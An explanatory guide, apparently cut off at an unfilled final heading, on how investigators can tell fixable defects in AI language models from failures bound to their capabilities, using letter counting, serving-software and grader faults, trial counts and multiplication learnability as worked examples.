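# How to tell a fixable defect in an AI model from a failure that comes with its capabilities

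## What makes a failure fixable or intrinsic

Some AI model failures disappear after a small change to the training data. Others come back after every repair, or go away only when the model also loses an ability that people wanted. After an incident, an investigator has to judge which kind has occurred, because that determines whether to repair the model and close the case or to treat the failure as lasting and limit what the model may do.

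A developer who mistakes a permanent failure for a fixable one will patch the reported examples, see the tests pass, and find the same failure a month later in different wording. Meanwhile, users rely on a model they believe is sound. Treating a fixable failure as permanent leaves users with errors that a little more training might have removed, or leads the developer to withdraw a useful function unnecessarily.

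People often call failures that last "intrinsic". The word means little unless the constraints are stated, because a failure may be permanent under one set of constraints and easy to remove under another. These constraints come from how developers build a model.

### How developers build a model

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its *weights* are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine the model's output for a given input. Its *architecture* is the arrangement of calculations that use the weights, including how the model takes in text. Developers choose the architecture, but the weights come from training, which adjusts them in small steps to improve a quantity called the *training objective*.

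Training usually runs in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict large amounts of text. *Post-training* covers the later stages that shape how the model behaves, including fine-tuning, which continues training on a smaller set of chosen examples. A common post-training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) breaks RLHF into three steps. First, people judge samples of the model's output. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to imitate those judgments. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its outputs score well with the reward model. The objective therefore changes from predicting text to scoring well on an approximation of human judgment.

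### The ladder of what one holds fixed

A claim that a failure is intrinsic becomes testable once it names the things that must stay as they are. These form a ladder, and each rung leaves more open to change than the one above it:

1. These weights. Only the elicitation can change, meaning the prompt, tools and settings that bring out what the model can do.
2. This training recipe. Developers can run the same training again from a new random start and get different weights.
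3. This objective. They can also change the data, the amount of training and the fine-tuning, while keeping the objective and the architecture.
4. This architecture. They can change the objective too.
5. The task itself. Everything else is open, including the architecture.

A repair that works on one rung also counts on every rung below, where developers have at least as much freedom. A failure that is permanent on one rung is therefore permanent on every rung above. For example, if the task itself makes a failure unavoidable, no choice of weights or data will help.

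### Miscounted letters as an example

Many models in 2024 answered two when asked how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". The usual explanation is that models receive text as tokens rather than individual letters. A tokenizer first cuts the text into frequent chunks of letters and gives the model a number for each chunk. *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (Conde, Martínez and colleagues, 2025) explains that OpenAI's GPT-4o receives "strawberry" as "str", "raw" and "berry", so to count the r's it must have learned how many each chunk contains. Developers accept this because chunks reduce the number of predictions the model has to make. The sentence "The capital of Spain is Madrid" takes 6 predictions with GPT-4o's tokens and would take 25 letter by letter.

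A better prompt can help without any change to the weights. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) describes a workaround that first asks for a list of the letters and then asks for the count in that list. With these two steps, ChatGPT answered correctly. An operator who can require both steps may need no other fix. But the workaround does not remove the narrower failure of miscounting when the model has to give the count straight away.

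Retraining a model with the same recipe seems unlikely to fix errors in counting letters. Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, had eight models from four companies count every letter in 10,000 words. Even the best, GPT-4o, made a mistake in 17% of the words. If the failure came from one unlucky training run, some of the eight models should have avoided it.

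New training data works much better. Conde and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on words labelled with their number of r's and tested it on 7,790 other words. The failure rate fell from 15.25% to 0.74%. Although the training covered only r, errors in counting m also fell, from 11.77% to 1.60%. Errors in counting a barely changed (12.98% to 12.62%), so the improvement generalized to only some untrained cases.

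*StringLLM* (2024) offers some evidence that such training need not damage other abilities. Fine-tuning three open models on string handling raised their accuracy on it by about 39 to 57 points, while their average on three general benchmarks changed by between −1.35 and +0.51 points. The models answered by writing short programs, so the result applies more to string handling in general than to counting in one step.

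On the lowest rung, developers may also change how the model takes in text. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) kept the tokenizer and training data but added spelling information to the model's internal representation of each token. In a model with under a billion parameters (weights), correct letter counts rose from 12.6% to 27.4%, a real gain but still a poor score. *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) dropped the tokenizer and trained models on bytes, units about the size of one letter. The largest byte model replaced letters in real words correctly every time, against 32% for a tokenized model of similar size that had seen about the same text. On random strings the tokenized model reached 94.8%, probably because the tokenizer has few chunks that match such strings and so leaves their letters nearly separate. However, replacing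 letters is a different task from counting them, and the byte models also had two training aids that the tokenized models lacked.

Researchers still dispute how much of the miscounting comes from tokens. Fu and colleagues found that errors correlated only weakly with the number of tokens in a word (0.14 to 0.30, depending on the model) and more strongly with the number of repeated letters (0.45 to 0.72). They concluded that models recognise the letters but fail to count them correctly. In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2025) likewise found that word length and the true count mattered more for counting than tokenization did, though long tokens made it harder for models to locate a letter inside a word. Both studies compare different words in models that use tokens, so they can't show how a model without tokens would perform.

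*Bolmo* (2025) comes closer to separating the causes. Its developers converted an existing tokenized model to bytes and trained it further, and its score on a test of letter and word manipulation rose from 56.9 to 78.6. But the original model reached 72.9 when it kept its tokenizer and received the same additional training, so about three quarters of the gain needed no change of architecture.

The task itself is not an obstacle either, since, as Uzan and Pinter point out, a simple function in an ordinary programming language counts letters without error. Fine-tuning nearly removed GPT-4o's errors in counting the letter r without changing its tokenizer, so tokenization did not make those errors intrinsic. The broader weakness has lasted longer. In January 2026, Rabe and colleagues reported that many models had improved on the "strawberry" question, but that small variants of it still caused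 errors in recent models.

### How other authors draw the line

Casper and colleagues explicitly hold RLHF fixed when they classify its limitations. They call a limitation tractable if better practice within RLHF could address it, and fundamental if overcoming it would require a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. One tractable problem is that human evaluators make simple mistakes for lack of time, attention or care. Better working conditions and quality checks reduce these mistakes. A fundamental problem is that humans cannot judge performance on difficult tasks well. In an experiment they cite, evaluators with unlimited time still missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. More care does not solve this problem, and for tasks beyond human ability the only solution is to stop relying on human judgment in the way RLHF does.

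The paper acknowledges that the distinction is soft and that some items are marginal, including simple human mistakes, which no one can eliminate entirely. The criterion is still usable because a reader can tell what would count against a label. A problem that is "fundamental" in this sense might still be solved completely by a different method.

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) uses "fundamental" in a different sense, for failures that are usually intrinsic to the architecture and appear across many different tasks. It separates these from application-specific limitations, which show up in particular domains, and from robustness issues, where small variations in a question change the result. This definition combines a failure's cause with its breadth, but new data may fix a broad failure, and a narrow one may persist whatever is tried.

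The survey's own entries show the difficulty. It classes counting as fundamental, but the causes it names include the make-up of the training data, which is not part of the architecture. It also classes as fundamental the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to infer "B is A". Yet the explanations it collects attribute this failure to a training objective that runs in one direction only, and BERT, an older language model that learns from the words on both sides of a gap, does not show it. The mitigations the survey lists include training on reversed facts, which leaves the architecture unchanged. The reversal curse is therefore at most intrinsic to an objective together with the usual data. A failure's breadth still matters for deciding which failure to work on first, but it is weak evidence about whether the work will succeed.

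Software security has an older version of this distinction. *Avoiding the top 10 software security design flaws* (Arce, Clark-Fisher and colleagues, 2014) defines a bug as an implementation problem and a flaw as the result of a mistake or oversight in the design. One flaw on its list is mixing data with instructions, which also underlies prompt injection, where a model follows commands contained in text it reads. SANS's *Different ways of looking at security bugs*, which takes the distinction from the security author Gary McGraw, adds that design flaws cost more to change, while implementation bugs are smaller, easier to fix and more numerous. Practitioners have not agreed on the distinction. On the Secure Coding mailing list in 2006, one contributor called the passage from architecture to implementation "blurry", and another objected that "bug" and "flaw" mean exactly the same thing.

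A model's architecture and objective resemble a software design, and its weights resemble an implementation, but the comparison has limits. A flaw in software takes a lot of work to repair, but it isn't permanent. Programmers can also usually find a bug in code that somebody wrote, but nobody wrote a model's weights, so an investigator mostly has to infer the nature of a failure from the model's behaviour.

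### Capability-intrinsic failures

None of these definitions covers how a repair affects the rest of the model. Without that condition, almost every failure would count as fixable, because a crude repair is nearly always available. For example, making a model refuse every question would stop it from miscounting letters, but it would also stop it from giving useful answers.

A *failure mode* is a kind of wrong or unwanted behaviour that a model shows repeatedly under describable conditions. With the stated things held fixed, a failure mode is a *fixable defect* if developers can remove it without material loss of useful capability, and a *capability-intrinsic failure* if they cannot remove it without losing some capability that makes the model useful. These are working definitions, and neither of the last two terms is standard in the literature.

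For a more exact version, the investigator should choose a tolerated failure rate ε and a tolerated loss of capability δ before testing. Let S be the set of models that developers could reach while holding the stated things fixed. The failure is a fixable defect if at least one model in S fails at a rate of ε or less and loses no more than δ of the present model's useful capability. Otherwise, the failure is capability-intrinsic.

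A judgment that a failure is fixable or intrinsic should state the computing budget it assumes. Wang and colleagues found that byte models predicted text better than tokenized models with the same number of parameters, but worse than tokenized models given the same training compute. Whether removing the tokenizer makes a model less capable therefore depends on whether the developer has to hold parameter count or training compute fixed.

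Under this definition, one successful repair proves that a failure is fixable, but failed repairs don't prove that it is intrinsic, because no one can search the whole of S.

### Never zero and never small

People often confuse the claim that a permanent failure's rate can never reach zero with the claim that nobody can make that rate small. In the terms above, ε is 0 in the first claim and some level that matters in practice in the second.

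The labels used by Casper and colleagues show how easily the claims are confused. They call evaluators' simple mistakes tractable, although such mistakes will never disappear entirely. A reward model can also generalise wrongly even from correctly labelled data. They call this problem fundamental because no finite sample perfectly represents an unlimited range of cases, but they add that better sampling can and should reduce it. Both problems can therefore be reduced but not eliminated, yet one is labelled tractable and the other fundamental. Impossibility theorems about hallucination (the production of false statements) need to be read with the same care to establish which claim they prove.

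The fine-tuned GPT-4o still miscounted the letter r in 57 of 7,790 words, about a twentieth of the original rate. At the new rate, a service handling a million such questions would give more than 7,000 wrong answers. A proof that the rate can never reach zero is a reason to keep checking the output, but not to stop repairing the model. Giving up on repair would require evidence that the rate can never be made small, which is much harder to obtain.

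### Five markers

Since no one can search every possible repair, an investigator has to work from *markers*, observable properties of a failure that count as evidence for or against its being capability-intrinsic. No published standard combines the following five, each stated in the form that points towards an intrinsic failure:

- The training objective favours the behaviour, so that someone who knew only the objective could have predicted the failure.
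- The failure becomes more frequent as models grow larger, receive better training or reason for longer.
- Models that different teams trained independently fail in the same way, and nothing they share, such as training data, explains the resemblance.
- The failure returns when testers who know how a targeted fix works try to bring it back.
- Every change that brings the failure rate down to a tolerable level also takes away some useful capability.

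## Confirm that the model is at fault and measure how often it fails

The five markers describe a model, so they mislead whenever the fault lies somewhere else. Serving software runs the model, a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) comes before the user's text, and tools return results to the model. In a test, a grader also decides whether each answer is correct. A fault in any of these parts can look like a fault in the model, and retraining won't remove it.

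### Write the failure down and replay it

A usable description of a failure includes a condition, a behaviour and a rate, such as "When a prompt asks for the number of r's in an English word and the model has no tools, it gives a wrong number in 4% of trials." *A Systematic Approach for Large Language Models Debugging* (2026) recommends describing the problem in practical terms and finding where it is most visible before looking for the root cause. It also recommends systematic evidence over anecdotes, which here means counting successes as well as failures.

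The investigator then replays the failing cases, along with some that succeeded, on the same weights and changes one part at a time:

- Run the weights on other hardware, or through another company's service, to test the serving software.
- Remove the system prompt, then put it back line by line.
- Switch the tools off, or replace them with saved results that are known to be correct.
- Have people mark a sample of the answers without seeing the grader's verdicts.

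If the failure rate drops sharply after one of these changes, the changed part contributed to the failure. If the rate stays about the same after all four, the weights are the most likely cause. Weights count as the same only if they have the same numerical precision. Operators often quantize weights, which means storing them in a coarser format to save memory, and this can change the model's answers.

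Some developers already sort failures this way before they retrain. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent at the delivery company Meituan. When a confirmed failure comes from a tool, a written procedure or the surrounding software, the people who maintain that component repair it. Only the model's own errors become training data. However, a separate AI model attributes each failure to its source, so some attributions may be wrong.

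### Faults in serving software and prompts

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain of worse answers. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traces the complaints to three bugs in the serving software. The first sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour after a routine load-balancing change. The second made the software favour tokens that did not fit, so a few people who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply. The third was a compiler bug that corrupted a shortcut for finding the most probable next tokens.

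From outside, these bugs looked like an erratic model. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on whether debugging tools were running. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Ordinary benchmarks can miss such problems too because, as *FailureAtlas* (2026) points out, they assume that the infrastructure passes on prompts and answers unchanged.

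Comparing hosts would have helped here, because the second and third bugs never affected the outside platforms that serve Claude, and the routing error peaked at only 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock, one of those platforms. But a replay can be inconclusive. Anthropic could not reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4 and withdrew the suspect change from that model as a precaution.

Prompts and default settings cause similar confusion. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, reported a decline in quality while the API, which gives programmers direct access to the models, worked normally. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three causes: Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and a new line in the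 system prompt limited the length of replies. Weeks of testing before release had shown no harm from that line. Engineers found the harm only when they removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models.

People who run open models assemble the serving software themselves, so more such faults can arise. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 705 failures that users of the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models had reported by April 2025. It attributed 45.7% to the software and hardware environment and 25.4% to the users' own configuration. These totals overstate the risk of wrongly blaming the model, because 61.1% of the failures were crashes, which few people would mistake for learned behaviour. The same two causes account for 139 (58%) of the 239 cases of wrong output. Another 41 came from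 faulty text processing, such as mishandling the special markers that structure a conversation.

The study shows that wrong or garbled output from an open model often has an ordinary software cause. It cannot show how often the models themselves were at fault, because its list of causes has no category for behaviour learned in training, so the researchers had to assign every diagnosed failure to another cause.

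### Faults in the grader

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. The model reads a description of each problem and changes the code, and its solution counts as correct only if it passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, mostly tests that reject correct solutions. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required particular implementation details, such as, in one case, a specific function name that was not in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

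The 59.4% is the share of faulty problems among those OpenAI chose because a model had failed on them. These 82 faulty problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. The share within the selected group is the relevant one for diagnosing failures, because more than half of the persistent o3 failures that someone might have studied as weaknesses of the model were on faulty problems.

Errors in a benchmark can also hide failures. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact wording for some problems, which shows that the models had seen those problems in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

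Expert review reduces these faults but doesn't eliminate them. Three experts checked each problem in SWE-bench Verified before OpenAI published it in 2024. After its audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*). In *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) chose SWE-bench Verified so that they could confidently attribute failures to the models. When they analysed 243 failed attempts by hand, they found that the tests had occasionally rejected correct work.

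A bad grader is especially misleading because its errors look like an intrinsic failure. Models from different companies all fail the same broken test, and no repair to the models helps. If a grader wrongly rejects 3% of correct answers, even a perfectly repaired model will have a measured failure rate of 3%.

In *Beyond Leaderboards*, Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) report several grader faults from their tests of language models that translate code from one database system to another. A single network outage was recorded as 109 failed translations. An empty translation scored better than the real system on every headline measure they had published, partly because the grader counted two programs that produced no output as a perfect match. A language model used as a judge changed its verdict on 16.2% of items when given them again, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness.

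They now check for outages first, then for faults in the test software. Next they score a system that does nothing, to see whether it gets credit, and compare the result with random variation between runs. They examine the model and the software around it last. They argue that a fault in the measuring equipment can look like any fault in the system, but never the reverse. The reverse can happen, since a model that never stops writing can look like a network timeout. The order is still sensible, because checking a grader usually costs much less than retraining a model.

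### Abilities that the prompt does not bring out

A model may be able to do a task and still fail it because of how the prompt presents it. Cho (2026), in *It's Not the Size*, gave three small models 21 tasks, first as plain text and then inside tags marking the start of the task and the place for the answer. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, fully solved 9 tasks without the tags and 17 with them, so most of its initial failures came from the presentation rather than from inability. Even without the tags, 20 of its 21 answers were at least partly right, but seven broke the required format.

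The evidence is weak because Cho ran each task once, was the only person to score the answers, and tested Llama's two conditions in separate sessions. The other two models also scored lower with the tags, dropping from 16 to 15 and from 20 to 18, but differences that small could easily be chance.

The same experiment shows that testing only one model can easily lead to too broad a conclusion. Google's Gemma model exceeded a 500-character limit in every condition, even when Cho added planning, checking and retries. Cho at first treated such errors as a limit of the model that no surrounding software could fix. But the other two models received full marks on that task with the same additions.

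Four changes help to reveal a hidden ability:

- Try several prompts, including one that asks for intermediate steps. Results don't carry over reliably: Grynets and colleagues found that one prompt change raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points on one deployment and lowered it by 3.4 on another.
- Allow more attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 96% chance of at least one success in 64 independent attempts. This is informative only when a correct answer is hard to guess.
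- Provide tools, such as a calculator or a way to run code. Success then shows what the model can do with the tool, and the unaided failure may remain.
- Put a worked example in the prompt, with a different answer from the one being tested. If the failure disappears, the model had probably misread the request or the format.

The investigator should choose the best prompt on one set of cases and measure it on another, because the top score among many prompts is partly luck. The investigator should also record the failure rate under both the ordinary prompt and the best prompt found. If a better prompt alone makes the model succeed, the failure is fixable on the first rung of the ladder, without changing the weights. If the model fails under every prompt tried, that is weaker evidence that the failure can't be fixed, because a better prompt may exist or the model may lack a skill that more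 training could supply.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a model completes 300 independent trials without failing. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^300. This chance falls to 5% when p is 0.99%, so the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives approximately the same bound. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, so 300 trials can't confirm a repair if the tolerated rate ε is that low.

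The trials must be independent. Asking about 30 words ten times each also gives 300 answers, but answers about the same word tend to succeed or fail together. If their correlation is 0.5, the 300 answers carry roughly as much information as 55 independent trials, and the upper bound rises to about 5%.

Comparing a model before and after a repair takes more trials than most people expect. Suppose a fix halves the letter-counting failure rate from 4% to 2%. In 300 trials before and 300 after, the expected result is 12 failures and then 6. But even if the fix did nothing, 18 failures would split at least that unevenly nearly a quarter of the time. The usual formula for the number of trials needed on each side is

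n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates before and after. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For a fall from 4% to 2%, the answer is about 1,140 trials before the repair and another 1,140 after it. A 90% chance of detection takes about 1,530 on each side.

Large improvements take far fewer trials to detect. Conde and colleagues measured a fall from 15.25% to 0.74% for the letter r, which could be detected with roughly 60 words on each side of the comparison.

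Using the same prompts before and after the repair can also reduce the number of trials needed. In the best case, where each prompt gives a stable result and the repair causes no new failures, about 390 prompts are enough to detect the fall from 4% to 2%. Grading errors can increase the number needed. If the grader wrongly rejects 3% of correct answers, the measured failure rates become 6.9% and 4.9%, and the number of trials needed on each side roughly doubles to 2,300.

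A striking transcript is one trial, usually shared because the model failed. It shows that the failure can happen but gives almost no information about how often it does. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 requests, a service that handles a million requests a day would produce about ten such transcripts daily, and each would look the same if the failure occurred in half of all requests. The transcript also cannot show whether the request reached a misconfigured server. It is most useful as the first case to replay, several hundred times on the same weights and then with the wording varied.

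## Check whether the model was only undertrained

When replays show that a failure comes from the weights and the model lacks a skill, people often blame the architecture. Multiplication is a well-known example. In early 2023, researchers led by Nouha Dziri of the Allen Institute for AI asked GPT-4 to multiply numbers, and it got 59% right with three-digit numbers but only 4% with four-digit numbers. In January 2025, Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* reported these scores among results "suggesting a hard limit" to the abilities of language models.

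Such scores describe one set of weights. A claim about the architecture covers every possible set, and training visits only a tiny fraction of them. A missing skill can have any of three causes:

- Expressivity: no setting of the weights would let this architecture do the task.
- Learnability: a suitable setting exists, but training does not find it.
- Too little training: the usual method would find a suitable setting, but developers stopped too early or lacked the right data.

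*Undertrained failures* disappear with more or better training on the same architecture. They come from too little training or from problems of learnability, where the architecture can represent a solution but training doesn't find it. A failure caused by a limit of expressivity, where the architecture can't represent the solution at all, remains until the architecture changes.

### Observations that separate the causes

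The most direct way to show that a model can represent a solution to a task is to write down weights that do the task. Godey and Artzi (2026) did this in *Lost in Backpropagation* for an artificial language in which every sequence repeats a single symbol. They proved that a transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, can predict these sequences almost perfectly however many symbols the language has. But when they trained a transformer with over 100 million parameters, learning became harder as they added symbols. With the largest vocabularies, none of the learning rates (the size of each training step) they tried worked properly.

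Their explanation is that corrections to the model must pass back through its last layer, which has far fewer dimensions than the language has symbols, so most of the training signal is lost. But the amount of training text stayed the same as the number of symbols grew, so each symbol appeared about 40,000 times when there were 1,024 symbols and only about 300 times when there were 131,072. The experiment rules out limited expressivity as the cause, but some of the difficulty may come from having fewer examples of each symbol.

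Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025), in *Mind The Gap*, automate the construction with a compiler that turns an algorithm into weights for a graph neural network, a type of network that passes information between connected points. They can then compare the compiled weights with trained ones. They found breadth-first search, which explores many points at once, easier to train than depth-first search, which follows one path at a time. They also modified the network to make some algorithms fit. An investigator who does this has to modify the trained network in the same way, because a constructed solution only proves what its own architecture can do.

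For most practical skills, such as summarising a contract, nobody can write down weights that would prove a network capable of the task. A trained model that succeeds is equally good proof if it has the same architecture and size. A useful test is therefore to retrain the network with a different *loss* (the error that training tries to reduce) or data format. If the network then learns the task, the obstacle was learnability, but if it still fails, the cause remains open.

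A learning curve helps to detect too little training. It plots the failure rate against the number of training steps or examples, preferably for several random starts and separately for training cases and new ones:

- If both failure rates are still falling, more training will probably help.
- If the model handles the training cases but fails new ones, it probably needs more varied data.
- If it cannot learn even the training cases and the curve is flat, more of the same training will probably not help. The obstacle may be learnability or expressivity.

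Dziri's team fine-tuned GPT-3 on 1.8 million multiplications. According to Quanta Magazine, the model did well on new problems that resembled its training data. But it multiplied four-digit by three-digit numbers correctly only 2% of the time, even though the training data included three-digit by three-digit and two-digit by four-digit products. More examples of the sizes already in the training data would probably not have fixed this.

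### Multi-digit multiplication

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) used all of these observations on one small case, a two-layer transformer they trained to multiply four-digit numbers and give the answer without written working.

To see what the network must learn, number the digits of the two factors from the right, as a₀, a₁ and so on for one and b₀, b₁ and so on for the other. Long multiplication finds digit k of the product as follows:

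sₖ = sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k

tₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁

cₖ = tₖ mod 10

rₖ = ⌊tₖ / 10⌋

Here sₖ is the sum of the products that belong in column k, rₖ₋₁ is the carry from the column to the right (zero for the first column), tₖ is the running sum, and cₖ is the digit to write down. For 12 × 34, the first column gives 2 × 4 = 8. The second gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so the digit is 0 and the carry is 1. The third gives 1 × 3 plus the carry, which is 4, so the answer is 408.

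The middle digits of a product depend on many distant inputs, which researchers call a long-range dependency. When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, even the fourth digit from the right depends on ten products of digits.

Ordinary training on 80,800 multiplications stalled after 13 passes through the data. The network got about 81% of individual digits right but only about 1% of whole products. Continuing to 60 passes changed nothing, and a network with 12 layers did no better. Separate learning curves for each digit showed that the network quickly learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, later learned the third from the right, and never learned the four in between.

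Bai and colleagues then trained the same two-layer network with a method called implicit chain of thought. The first training examples included the written steps of the calculation. On each later pass, the researchers removed more of these steps, until only the question and the answer remained. This network correctly calculated all 1,000 products in a test set.

The researchers compared the two networks by changing one digit of a factor and checking how the scores for each answer digit changed. The successful network's scores changed for the correct digits, but the failed network's scores for the middle digits did not change with some of the inputs that determine them. The successful network computed products of digit pairs early, stored them at earlier positions in the text and retrieved them when needed.

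The researchers tested this diagnosis by again training the network without written steps, this time with an added loss term that penalised it for failing to predict the running sum tₖ at each digit. Accuracy rose to 99%.

The architecture could therefore express the solution, and extra passes did not help, so the obstacle was learning it. Implicit chain of thought fixed the failure on the third rung of the ladder, by changing the data while keeping the architecture and the next-token objective the same.

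The repair requires someone who already knows the algorithm and can supply its steps or running sums, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their added loss suits only this task. Their claim that size does not help rests mainly on one larger network. They cite an earlier team's fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter model that stalled at 95% accuracy, far above 1%, so a larger model or a different training method may help considerably.

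In March 2026, Wei argued in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* that the dependency comes from how people present the problem. Wei wrote two binary numbers along the sides of a grid and filled each cell with the product of its row's bit and its column's bit. One simple rule, applied repeatedly, moves these values diagonally into the first column and passes on the carries. Every step uses only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters learned the rule from numbers of up to 6 bits and then correctly multiplied every tested pair, including numbers of 4,096 bits.

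The transformer still failed with the new layout. Wei gave the same grid to five other networks, three of them transformers. All five learned to perform a single step perfectly but failed when they had to repeat it on grids larger than those in training. Wei therefore treats the layout and the architecture as one choice. The network also received the correct result of each step during training, so it learned the steps of a known algorithm and did not have to discover one.

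Wei's result concerns the lowest rung and shows that the task itself is no obstacle. It does not contradict Bai and colleagues, because a developer who keeps the transformer and writes numbers in a line still has to deal with the long-range dependency.

### Seven theories against trained models

Mathematicians have tried to establish which tasks transformers can do. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, October 2026) compared seven of these theories with transformers' actual behaviour on 19 tasks. Six of the theories concern expressivity. One of them, TC⁰, models a transformer as an electronic circuit with a fixed number of layers. Another, C-RASP, is a small programming language whose programs translate directly into transformer weights, so every program in it is a constructed solution.

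Only the Sensitivity theory concerns learnability. Sensitivity is the average number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped. For *parity* (whether a string contains an odd number of ones), flipping any bit changes the answer, so sensitivity equals the string's length, n. For *majority* (whether most bits are ones), it grows only in proportion to √n. When sensitivity is high, even a slight change to a good set of weights ruins it, so such weights are hard to find in training.

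The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on inputs of increasing size. C-RASP correctly predicted the outcome for 16 of the 19 tasks, and TC⁰ for 10. Sensitivity correctly predicted the outcome for six of the nine tasks it covers. Predictions of failure were right more often than predictions of success, because training may never find a solution that exists in theory.

A theory can correctly predict a failure but give the wrong reason for it. Several expressivity theories correctly predict that transformers fail at parity as strings get longer. But the small transformers failed on strings of only eight bits and did little better than guessing even on their training examples. There are only 256 such strings, few enough for a network of this size to memorise in principle. Altabaa and colleagues conclude that the main barrier is learning.

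Other tasks also gave evidence about the cause:

| Task | What small transformers did | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Add two binary numbers | Succeeded only on small inputs; results varied between random starts and improved with more data | Learnability and too little data |
| Say whether a graph contains a given connection | Failed when training gave feedback only on the final answer; learned when it gave feedback on every connection | Learnability |
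| Match brackets of one type, nested to any depth | Succeeded up to length 64; in a separate test, one run with one of 27 designs handled length 256 after training on lengths up to 32 | Learnability, since C-RASP provides a constructed solution |
| Say whether a path joins two points in a graph | Failed even with eight points | Possibly expressivity, since all six expressivity theories predict failure |

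The path-finding task is the best candidate for a limit of expressivity, but the experiment does not prove one. Some of the predictions depend on unproven mathematical conjectures. They also describe what happens as graphs grow without limit, so they do not explain a failure on a graph with eight points.

Altabaa and colleagues tested five large pretrained models without task-specific training and with step-by-step reasoning switched off. These models could tell whether a graph contained a given connection, which the small transformers had failed to learn. But on long inputs they failed at the majority task and at looking up an item by its position in a list, both of which the small transformers had learned.

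If a small transformer can learn majority, the architecture is unlikely to be the reason a large model fails at it. More likely causes are the large model's tokenizer, its training data or the many other tasks it had to learn. Elicitation also matters, since GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at the largest size tested when reasoning was switched on.

### Predicting which failures training will repair

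Knowing in advance which failures training will repair would save a lot of effort. In *The Missing Primitive* (October 2026), Xing, Dai and colleagues tested a way of sorting failures for this purpose. They wrote down the key idea behind the solution to each of 182 difficult mathematics problems, such as a quantity that stays the same throughout a process. When a model failed to solve a problem, they asked it to state the key idea from the problem alone. They also gave it the idea and asked it to try again.

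They call a failure *discovery-limited* if the model could not find the idea but solved the problem once given it, and *capability-limited* if the model still failed after being given the idea. "Capability-limited" means that the model lacked an ability, not that the failure is capability-intrinsic.

The researchers then trained three Qwen3.5 models, with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on 709 problems from doctoral qualifying exams. They used three methods: ordinary fine-tuning on written proofs; a method in which a copy of the model is given the proof and guides the model's own attempts; and ABSORB, a variant of the second method in which the copy is given only the key idea. Together, the three models had 147 failures of each kind.

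| Training method | Discovery-limited failures repaired | Capability-limited failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on proofs | 20.4% | 6.8% |
| Guidance from a copy that sees the proof | 21.1% | 8.2% |
| ABSORB | 23.8% | 10.2% |

Training thus repaired discovery-limited failures two to three times as often as capability-limited ones. This difference helps in deciding what to work on first, but it only weakly predicts whether training will repair a particular failure. Even with ABSORB, more than three quarters of the discovery-limited failures remained, while training repaired 15 of the 147 capability-limited ones.

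Some of these repairs may also be due to chance. Xing and colleagues counted a failure as repaired if the model answered wrongly before training and correctly afterwards. A model that solves a problem one time in five will sometimes fail the first time and succeed the second without having learned anything. Such problems are probably more common among the discovery-limited failures, since the model can solve those with a hint. Running the model twice before training would show how many failures disappear by chance.

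The training also made some correct answers wrong. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the 182 problems from 38.5% to 32.4%. ABSORB raised accuracy for all three models, by 1.1 to 5.5 percentage points. The study used one family of models and one random seed, so the repair rates might differ considerably with other models or seeds.

### ARC-AGI-2 and "The Illusion of Thinking"

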